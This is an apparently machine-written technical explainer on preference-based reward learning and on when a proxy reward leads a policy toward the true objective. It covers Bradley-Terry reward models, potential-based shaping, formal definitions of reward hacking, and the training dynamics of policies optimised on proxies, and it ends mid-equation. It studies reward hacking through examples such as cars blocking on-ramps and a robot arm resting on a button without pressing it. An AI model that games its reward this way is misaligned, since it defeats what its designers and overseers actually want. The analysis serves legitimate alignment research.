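# When a Proxy Reward Leads a Learned Policy Toward the True Objective in Preference-Based Reward Learning

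## What is a proxy reward, and how are rewards learned from preferences?

Preference-based reward learning trains robots and other automatic controllers when nobody can write down exactly what they should do. People judge which of two behaviours is better, a program fits a reward function to many such judgements, and the controller then learns to maximise that reward. Designers often have a rough reward before anyone compares behaviours. This is a *proxy reward*, or proxy. It stands in for the *true reward*, which would express what people actually want and which the learner never observes directly.

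Proxy rewards and preference-based reward learning are both ideas from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to receive more.

### A robot arm and a button

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) train a simulated robot arm to press a button, and they print the task's true reward in full. The task lasts 500 steps. At each step the arm is in some *state*, here a list of 39 numbers that includes the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper and the position of the button. The controller picks an *action*, a small movement of the hand or gripper, and the simulator computes the next state. The *policy* is the rule for picking an action in each state. A *trajectory* is one run from start to finish, and a *segment* is a short stretch of it.

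Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, however the arm got there. The *return* of a trajectory $\tau$ is the discounted sum of its rewards,

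$$R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

and the return of a policy is the expected value of that sum when the policy picks the actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. *Regret* is the shortfall: the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy in question.

In the button task, the true reward has two parts. The arm earns up to 2 points per step for bringing its hand close to the button. Once the hand is within a distance of 0.05, it can earn up to 8 more, depending on how far the button has gone in. A designer without that formula might use the negative distance between hand and button as a proxy. This is quite reasonable, since it takes one line of code and draws the hand to the right place. But a hand that rests on the button without pushing it already earns the highest possible proxy reward, while missing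 most of the 8 points for pressing.

Proxies need not be handwritten. Cao and colleagues also have a language model write one as code, and derive another from recorded demonstrations.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines a reward as misspecified when the best policy for it has a lower true return than the best policy for the true reward. An arm that only rests on the button would be a mild case. In one of the paper's examples, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic, and they block a highway on-ramp because the cars already on the highway go faster if nobody joins. Getting high proxy reward through behaviour that is poor under the true reward is called *reward hacking*.

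### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built on earlier work to make learning from comparisons practical for deep neural networks. Learning by trial and error can take thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. So they had people judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and used those judgments to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts a reward for any state and action, to supply the remaining rewards. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently.

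*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into four phases: collecting trajectories, eliciting preferences, inferring the reward and optimising the policy.

In the button task, the current policy moves the arm and a program cuts segments out of the recordings. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and Cao and colleagues use 50 steps. A thousand segments make almost half a million pairs, too many to show, so the program has to choose among them. Even *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), where a vision-language model does the labelling for a simulated arm, fixes the number of comparisons per round for this reason. Some methods draw pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models side by side and picked the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though this made results worse on some tasks.

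A person watches both segments and picks the better one. In some versions, the person can also declare a tie or decline to answer, and pairs without an answer are left out of the data.

Turning these answers into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring segment A to segment B depend only on the difference between their returns, which is how *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) writes it:

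$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)}$$

Here $R$ is the sum of the reward model's outputs over the segment, usually without a discount when the segment is short. If A has a return of 2 and B a return of 1, the model predicts that people would choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal returns give 0.5, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Returns of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, so comparisons between segments of equal length determine differences in reward but not its overall level.

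The reward model learns from the answers by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum \big[\,y\log P(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log P(B\succ A)\,\big],$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $y$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if B, and ½ for a tie. For a clear choice, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the person gave. If the person picks A in the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If the person picks B, it is about 1.31. The correction that follows is larger when the answer was unexpected: the slope of the loss with respect to the gap in returns has a size of 0.27 when the person agrees with the model and 0.73 when the person does not. An expected answer widens the gap a little. A surprising one narrows it, and with more force.

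The return of a short segment is the sum of the rewards at its steps, so each comparison gives every step in the segment the same training signal. A single answer doesn't show whether the segment was preferred for the arm's smooth approach or for its final jab at the button. The network can separate the two only after many comparisons, in which some segments have one and some have the other.

People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the predicted probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95, however large the gap in reward.

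The policy then trains on the reward model's output with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the improved policy produces new trajectories, and the process repeats. Cao and colleagues ask for 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, for a total of 5,000 comparisons on the button task. New comparisons are needed because the agent can reach situations that the early ones did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start, this happened and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

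### Simulated teachers, and how people differ from them

The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, one person would need four to seven hours to make 5,000 comparisons, and Cao and colleagues repeat each training run ten times. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use 6,241 comparisons per round in one of their tasks, which is to set lockdown rules in a simulated epidemic. Only an expert could judge those comparisons competently.

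Researchers often replace the human labeler with a *simulated teacher*, a program that labels comparisons using a known true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for this in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning. The labels arrive immediately, and experimenters can measure how much true reward the finished policy earns, which they can't do with a real person because nobody has access to that person's reward function.

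Many algorithms never get beyond this stage. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports that, in a review of work from 2012 to 2024, fewer than half of the proposed algorithms were tested with people other than their authors. The review, in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), left out research on language models, so the figure describes robotics, games and similar control problems.

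The simplest simulated teacher always picks the segment with the higher true return. Lee and colleagues added imperfect ones: a teacher that chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one that puts more weight on the end of a segment, and others that skip poor pairs or declare ties. Two leading algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did badly when some were wrong. Adding this kind of noise is still the standard way to make simulated teachers more realistic. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses scripted labellers and changes 16% or 28% of their answers.

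A bigger difference than random errors is probably that the standard simulated teacher adds up reward over a clip, whereas people also consider where the behaviour is heading. Suppose the hand starts far from the button and moves straight toward it in one clip, and idles near the button in another. The idle clip can easily have the higher total reward, but many people would still choose the other. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, found cases like this in a task where a four-legged robot crosses a maze. The people labelling clips took the robot's direction into account, while the scripted teacher did not. Across all the paper's tasks, the human and scripted labels often disagreed.

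Cao and colleagues saw something similar in a study with five volunteers. Although the screen showed each segment's true return for reference, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return in pairs like the one they illustrate, because a movement that scores well can still look clumsy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having their simulated teacher compare whole trajectories, citing earlier findings that sums of reward over short segments match human judgement poorly.

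How far this distorts results is less clear. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On one task people did better, apparently because the instructions told them to favour a robot that stood upright, which helped. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between simulated and human feedback, but they had eight participants, who rated behaviours one at a time instead of comparing them. Kim and colleagues found that older methods did worse with people than with the scripted teacher on some easy tasks. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports the reverse for one method, whose performance dropped sharply when the scripted teacher replaced people. A method could therefore do better or worse with human labels than with a simulated teacher. Results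 with a simulated teacher do show that the method can recover a reward from labels that mostly follow one, but they don't test the assumption that people's judgements follow such a reward.

### Training on a proxy, and correcting one

A designer can train a policy on the proxy alone. People may then inspect the result and rewrite the reward by hand. Alternatively, the designer can use preferences to correct the proxy, for instance by fitting a *correction term*, a learned function added to the proxy so that the sum agrees with the comparisons. In the button task, the distance proxy already rewards moving to the button, so the comparisons would only be needed to distinguish pushing the button from resting on it.

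When preferences correct a proxy, the proxy also affects which behaviours people compare, because the segments come from a policy trained on it. A learner that starts from scratch moves randomly at first, and Lee and colleagues point out that these movements are neither varied nor coherent, so a teacher can convey little by choosing between them. With the distance proxy, the hand soon hovers around the button and occasionally pushes it by accident. A person who sees a push next to a near miss can give a useful answer. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that the proxy in their method steers early exploration toward the goal, which makes the segments easier to judge.

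But suppose the designer worries about damage and writes a proxy that rewards the arm for keeping clear of everything around it. The first policy holds the arm in the air. People carefully compare different ways of hanging in the air, and the reward model fits their answers well. But no segment contains a press, so the answers give no information about pressing. The training data has poor *coverage*, which is the extent to which the behaviours seen in training include those needed to tell good policies from bad ones. Another thousand comparisons from the same policy would not improve it.

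Evidence is mixed on whether correcting a proxy helps. Cao and colleagues added a learned correction to their proxies, and simulated arms and walking robots learned from fewer comparisons than they needed without a proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on a set of control tasks known for reward hacking, and it did poorly even after many comparisons. They suspect that Cao and colleagues' proxies led to a policy that "makes meaningful progress toward the true objective", and that their own proxies did not.

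This is a guess about the cause, and the two studies differ in other ways. The teacher in the robot experiments usually compares short segments and always picks the one with the higher return. The teacher in the reward-hacking experiments mostly compares whole trajectories and sometimes picks the one with the lower return. The two groups also train their policies with different algorithms. It remains to be shown that the direction in which a proxy leads the policy explains the difference between the success and the failure, and testing this first requires a definition of "progress toward the true objective."

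## What does it mean for a proxy to point toward the true objective?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the phrase "meaningful progress toward the true objective" in passing, and it could mean at least six things. The strongest meaning requires the proxy to rank every possible policy as the true reward does, while the weakest requires only that training on the proxy produce behaviour that people can usefully compare. There are theorems about the stronger meanings, but the two weakest matter most when preferences will correct the proxy anyway.

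### The same ranking of all policies

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward $R$, and $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ its return under the proxy $\tilde R$. The two rewards rank policies the same way if, for any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, $J_{\tilde R}(\pi) > J_{\tilde R}(\pi')$ exactly when $J_R(\pi) > J_R(\pi')$.

A proxy can meet this condition and still look very different from the true reward. Doubling every reward changes no comparison, for instance. A much larger freedom comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent an extra

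$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$. This is *potential-based shaping*, and it never changes which policy is best, whatever numbers the designer picks.

The proof takes a few lines. Add up the extra payments over the first $T$ steps of a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Everything in between cancels, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. If the potentials are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Since the policy doesn't affect the starting state, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which are optimal. In tasks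 that end, the potential of the final states has to be zero, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, in an early attempt to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, the experimenters rewarded riding toward the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles with radii of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates the problem with numbers. Each step has a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn $2-1=1$ in total, so without discounting the bicycle does better by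 repeating them forever than by finishing. With a potential that rises by 3 per step toward the goal, the step back loses an extra 3, so the two steps total $-2$ and repeating them no longer helps.

This theorem's guarantee applies only when a designer adds shaping to the true reward. A shaping term alone gives every policy the same return, so it can't serve as a proxy. The theorem also doesn't cover the distance proxy for the button task, because that proxy leaves out the reward for pressing.

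In the strongest sense, a proxy points toward the true objective when the two rank all policies the same way. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that two rewards do this if and only if they differ by some combination of shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

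Even two rewards that rank all policies identically can differ in how quickly an agent learns from them and in how they rank short clips. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that how much experience the agent needs still depends on the potential. Shaping cancels over a whole trajectory, but clips begin and end in different states, so the leftover potentials can change which clip has the higher return. Suppose $\Phi(s)$ is the best return obtainable from $s$. The shaped reward then averages zero for the best action and is negative for any other. A clip of the hand moving straight toward the button now has a higher return than a clip of it idling nearby, even where the original reward favours the idle one. This difference is harmless because both rewards still rank all policies identically, but a correction term trained on clips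 labelled by the original reward would use comparisons to remove it.

### The same best policy

A weaker requirement is that the best policies under the proxy are the best policies under the true reward, regardless of how the other policies are ranked. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, while the proxy gives 1 for each. Cleaning all three rooms is best under both rewards. But the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, 2 to 1, while the true reward ranks the kitchen higher, 3 to 2.5.

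That error is harmless if the robot cleans everything. But if its battery lasts only long enough to clean either the kitchen or the two smaller rooms, it makes the wrong choice. Similarly, reinforcement learning with neural networks often stops well short of the best policy, so it helps little if the proxy and the true objective agree only on what that policy is.

### Never trading true return for proxy return

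Skalse and colleagues therefore ask about every improvement along the way. They call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi)>J_{\tilde R}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi)<J_R(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are *unhackable* if raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. This condition is weaker than requiring both rewards to rank all policies the same way, because it allows ties.

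Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room, while the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. Its best policies still differ from those of the true reward, because leaving the kitchen dirty doesn't lower the proxy reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, hacking becomes possible, because cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward but less true reward than cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb for such cases is that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in.

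Sharing a best policy with the true objective doesn't guarantee that a proxy is unhackable, either. The proxy that gives a reward of 1 per room when the kitchen is worth 3 has the right best policy but is hackable.

The proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable when the robot must act deterministically, but it becomes hackable when the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so its proxy return and true return are both 0.1. Another policy always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy is hackable because the first policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return.

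This happens to almost every proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies alike or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that return is linear in *visit counts*. The visit count $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and

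$$J_R(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each policy is a point in a space with one axis per state-action pair. Each reward is a vector in the same space, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies along that vector.

Not every movement in this space is possible, since an agent can't leave a state more often than it enters it or starts there. Let $r$ and $\tilde r$ be the parts of the true and proxy arrows that lie along possible movements. (The parts that drop out are shaping terms, which affect no comparison.) Neither $r$ nor $\tilde r$ is zero unless that reward gives every policy the same return. Let $\theta$ be the angle between them, and take a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction

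$$d=\frac{r}{|r|}-\frac{\tilde r}{|\tilde r|}.$$

The true return changes by $\varepsilon|r|(1-\cos\theta)$ and the proxy return by $-\varepsilon|\tilde r|(1-\cos\theta)$, so unless $\theta$ is zero, one rises and the other falls. If the starting policy gives every action some probability, a small enough step in any possible direction gives another policy, and the starting and new policies then form a hackable pair. If $\theta$ is zero, the reward vectors point in the same direction and the rewards rank all policies alike.

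*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem again with a related argument, which uses the slopes of the two returns in policy space. It also extends the theorem to agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

Skalse and colleagues show that considering only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid this result. Both sets still contain a small region in which policies can vary in every direction, which is enough for the argument to hold.

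Finite sets of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, are an exception because a small change to a policy in the set may produce one outside it. Here Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies identically nor treats them all as equal. To find one, one can gradually change the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids any reward under which all policies tie. By the end, every strict comparison has reversed, so the first to reverse must have passed through a tie. The reward at that tie is the proxy, since it treats as equal two policies that the true reward distinguishes but has not yet reversed any comparison.

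*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a minor correction to the original theorem, adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed when there are only two policies, for example, because any reward that distinguishes them ranks them either as the true reward does or in reverse. A bigger limitation is that the theorem only shows that such a proxy exists, and the proxy is constructed from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

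Unhackability almost certainly can't explain why correction worked for Cao and colleagues and failed for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. It can't distinguish successful proxies from unsuccessful ones if both are hackable. Both teams train stochastic policies, so the finite exception doesn't apply. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which robot tasks don't have, but the button task is a direct example of a hackable pair. A hand that presses the button from slightly to one side earns less distance reward than one resting exactly on it, but far more true reward.

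Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even when the only policies that make it hackable have high true return and low proxy return. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find complicated policies of that kind, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments in which training on an imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Nearly all imperfect proxies are hackable under the definition, so hackability does little to distinguish those five settings from the other four.

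### Correlation on familiar behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that a designer chooses a proxy by picturing ordinary behaviour and picking a quantity that correlates with success under that behaviour. In their main illustration, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time. Average speed seems a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

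Their first definition turns this into a number. Choose a *base policy* $\pi_0$, such as a standard model of human driving, and look at the states and actions it visits, weighted by their discounted frequency. The proxy is *$r$-correlated* with the true reward if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a)-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-m}{\sigma}\right]=r>0,$$

where $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average proxy and true rewards over those visits and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed step by step on the base policy's behaviour. It excludes absurd proxies such as the negative of the true reward, which a definition based only on bad outcomes would let in.

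Under the second definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if this is true of one of its best policies. The base policy is a natural threshold because a designer whose optimised policy does worse would have done better to keep the base policy. In the traffic example, blocking the on-ramps raises the average speed but makes commutes arbitrarily long for everyone stuck there. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this problem did not show up in their behaviour.

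"Hackable" therefore has two meanings in this literature. Skalse and colleagues use it when the proxy and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, while Laidlaw and colleagues use it only when the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the policy the designer started with.

A proxy can correlate perfectly with the true reward under the base policy and still lead a trained agent to a very bad outcome. Suppose ordinary drivers, the base policy here, meet only two situations, equally often: flowing traffic, where both rewards are 1, and a jam, where both are 0. The correlation is exactly 1. It stays 1 if a blocked ramp has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −100, because ordinary drivers never block the ramp, but an agent trained on the proxy will. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make the same point in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward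 Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, noting that the definition of a correlated proxy lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the improvement in true return, but it requires the new policy to stay within the situations the base policy visits, and it weakens as the two policies diverge.

A proxy can also rank every policy correctly without correlating positively with the true reward. Suppose an agent needs three steps to walk down a corridor to a goal, only the last step has a true reward, which is 1, and $\gamma=0.9$. Shaping with potentials of 0, 5 and 10 along the corridor and 0 at the goal gives rewards of 4.5, 4 and −9 for walking straight there. Their discounted sum is 0.81, the same as the true return, and the shaping doesn't change the ranking of any policies. Yet with straight walking as the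 base policy, the correlation between the two rewards is about −0.85, because the only step with a true reward has the lowest shaped reward. This happens because the definition compares rewards one step at a time, while the ranking of policies depends on their returns over whole trajectories.

The strongest evidence on the disagreement between the two groups comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated on familiar behaviour in all five environments they tested. Training on the proxy alone still lowered the true return below the base policy's in every one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later saw correction fail on four of the same five tasks. A lack of correlation on familiar behaviour therefore doesn't explain these failures.

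### Training on the proxy improves the policy

The simplest way to define progress is by the result of training. Suppose we train a policy $\pi_0$ on the proxy with some algorithm for some length of time and get $\pi_1$. The proxy is *improving* if $J_R(\pi_1)>J_R(\pi_0)$.

The distance proxy can improve the policy even when it fails every stronger test. If the arm always starts in the same position and at first doesn't move, both rewards are constant over its behaviour, so their correlation is undefined. The proxy is also hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and its best policies include resting on the button. Yet once training adds some random movement, the hand reaches the button and earns up to 2 points per step for being close.

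Whether a policy has improved depends on where it started. An arm that learns to rest on the button has improved greatly if it began by moving at random, but has got worse if it already pressed the button half the time. The starting point can also affect which policy training finds. In three of their four tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues begin training from an existing reference policy. In the fourth, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, they start from random weights because they saw no reward hacking when they started from the reference policy, even though the environment and proxy were the same.

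The length of training also matters. Skalse and colleagues describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which the true and proxy returns rise together for a while, then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps climbing. Optimizing such a proxy helps at first but becomes harmful if training continues. A claim that a proxy makes progress toward the true objective is therefore incomplete without the starting policy, the learning algorithm and the length of training.

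### The behaviour teaches people's preferences

When people are going to compare behaviours, a proxy can be useful even if training on it doesn't improve the policy. A proxy is *instructive* if training on it produces behaviours that people can compare to rule out bad policies. Ideally, every reward function that fits their comparisons would then lead to a policy with low regret.

A simple model shows what this takes. Suppose the return of a clip is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ lists features of the clip, such as the time spent near the button and the time spent pressing it, and $w$ holds the unknown value of each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume this form in part of their theory. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on

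$$w\cdot\big(\phi(A)-\phi(B)\big).$$

If neither clip contains a press, the clips don't differ in the pressing feature, so the probability of the answer doesn't depend on the reward for a press. This is why comparing ways of hanging in the air gave no information about pressing. What the comparisons can teach depends on the range of differences between the clips, and neither a high proxy return nor a high true return guarantees a wide range.

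A proxy can therefore improve the policy without producing clips that help train the reward model. Suppose a policy trained on the distance proxy moves the hand to the button in every run and keeps it there without touching anything else. This policy is much better than the one it replaced, but every clip shows the hand on the button or on its way there, so people never see the button pressed, which is what they want. A clumsier policy that sometimes bumped the button would have had a lower proxy return, but its clips would have been more useful for training the reward model.

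The reverse can happen too. Cars that block an on-ramp make traffic worse than it was under human drivers, but almost anyone comparing a clip of the blocked ramp with one of ordinary driving can say which is better. That answer directly addresses the proxy's mistake by showing that the extra speed isn't worth the queue. If both clips come from the blocking policy, people can only choose between two blocked ramps.

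### Why the two weakest meanings matter most

The true reward always equals the proxy plus some correction, so in principle preferences can repair any proxy, however badly it ranks policies. A designer who plans to collect comparisons therefore doesn't need a proxy that satisfies the stronger meanings, such as ranking all policies correctly or being unhackable. Closer agreement with the true reward still helps somewhat, because it leaves less of the correction to learn.

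The way data is collected can prevent the proxy from being repaired, because each policy produces the clips that shape the next one. At least over several rounds, the reward must be instructive, so that the clips expose errors that matter, and improving, so that training moves the policy toward better behaviour, from which the next clips will come. A single bad round does little damage if its clips show what went wrong.

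Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' explanation of the failures conflates improvement with instructiveness. Their phrase "meaningful progress" suggests improvement, but their analysis of the tomato grid describes a lack of instruction. The clips came from a policy that kept to one part of the grid, so the answers gave no information about the rest. They conclude that exploiting a proxy does not necessarily explore well. They also report that relatively few preferences could repair the same proxies once their simulated teacher compared the trained policy with a reference policy, which didn't have to be good as long as the contrast was useful. Whether a proxy is instructive therefore depends partly on what its behaviour is compared with, and a designer can change that comparison without changing the proxy.

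## When does training on a proxy raise the true reward?

For an agent that makes a single choice, a short calculation gives the exact condition under which training on a proxy raises the true return. A similar condition applies to longer tasks.

### A single choice

Suppose a robot arm picks one of three complete behaviours: it waits, presses a button properly, or slams the button and breaks it. The proxy reward measures how far the button goes in and is 0, 0.6 and 1 for these behaviours, respectively. The true reward equals the proxy for waiting and pressing but is −1 for slamming. The starting policy waits with probability 0.70, presses with 0.29 and slams with 0.01.

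Policies of this kind usually store a score $\theta_i$ for each behaviour and turn the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Training changes the scores so that the proxy return rises. One method is the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. Each score then rises at a rate equal to the reward for that behaviour, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives. After training for a time $t$,

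$$p_i(t)\propto p_i(0)\,e^{t\tilde R_i}.$$

Differentiating this shows that the probability of behaviour $i$ changes at the rate $p_i(\tilde R_i-J_{\tilde R})$. It grows if the behaviour's proxy reward is above the current average and shrinks if it is below. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, a link that *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) had already made. The true return is $\sum_i p_iR_i$, so it changes at the rate

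$$\frac{dJ_R}{dt}=\sum_i p_i\,(\tilde R_i-J_{\tilde R})\,R_i=\mathrm{Cov}_p(R,\tilde R).$$

Training on the proxy raises the true return as long as the two rewards have a positive covariance under the current policy. The proxy return rises at a rate equal to the proxy's variance, which is never negative. As *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out, the proxy return can keep rising while the true return stalls or falls.

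In the example, the starting covariance is 0.064. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 0.28 and 0.30, gives a correlation of about 0.77, which most designers would be happy with. But the benefit doesn't last:

| Training time $t$ | Waits | Presses | Slams | Proxy return | True return | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.011 |
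| 5 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.25 | −0.080 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.86 | −0.44 | −0.145 |

The true return peaks at about $t=3.2$, when the arm slams the button in 9% of runs. To see why the covariance changes sign there, it helps to write it as a sum over pairs of behaviours:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_p(R,\tilde R)=\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,(R_i-R_j)(\tilde R_i-\tilde R_j).$$

A pair adds to the sum if both rewards rank it the same way, and subtracts if they disagree. At the start, almost all the weight is on waiting versus pressing, which the proxy ranks correctly. By $t=5$ the arm hardly ever waits, so that pair offers little further gain. Most of the weight has moved to pressing versus slamming, which the proxy ranks incorrectly.

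This also explains why hackability, as Skalse and colleagues define it, is a poor predictor of whether training on a proxy will raise the true reward. If the proxy ranks two behaviours in the wrong order, the mistake does little harm as long as the agent rarely produces one of them.

The true return can also recover after falling. Suppose the arm had a fourth behaviour with a starting probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 1. The table would look almost the same, but with enough further training the policy would come to favour the fourth behaviour, raising the true return to 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reviews theoretical work in which the true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. Adding the same constant to every reward makes the proxy numerically wrong everywhere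 but leaves every covariance unchanged, so it never causes a decline.

### The learning algorithm matters too

The ordinary gradient treats rare behaviours differently. Under it, the score of behaviour $i$ rises at the rate $p_i(\tilde R_i-J_{\tilde R})$, with an extra factor of $p_i$. By the chain rule, the true return then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ_R}{dt}=\sum_i p_i^2\,(R_i-J_R)(\tilde R_i-J_{\tilde R}).$$

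The two brackets are the behaviour's *advantages*, the amounts by which its true and proxy rewards exceed the current averages. Squaring the probability nearly removes rare behaviours from the sum. At the start of the example, slamming cancels about 13% of the improvement under the natural gradient but only 0.3% under the ordinary gradient.

The natural gradient and the ordinary gradient can even move the true return in opposite directions. If slamming also wrecked the arm and had a true reward of −10, the starting covariance would be −0.009, and the natural gradient would lower the true return from the first step. The ordinary gradient would initially raise it at a rate of 0.024, because slamming is too rare to affect that rate much.

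### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task, the proxy reward for an action says little about where the action leads. The relevant quantity is $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the natural-gradient update for this case, which multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its $Q$ value. For small steps, the true return then changes at the rate

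$$\frac{dJ_R}{dt}=\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big(Q_R(s,a),\,Q_{\tilde R}(s,a)\big),$$

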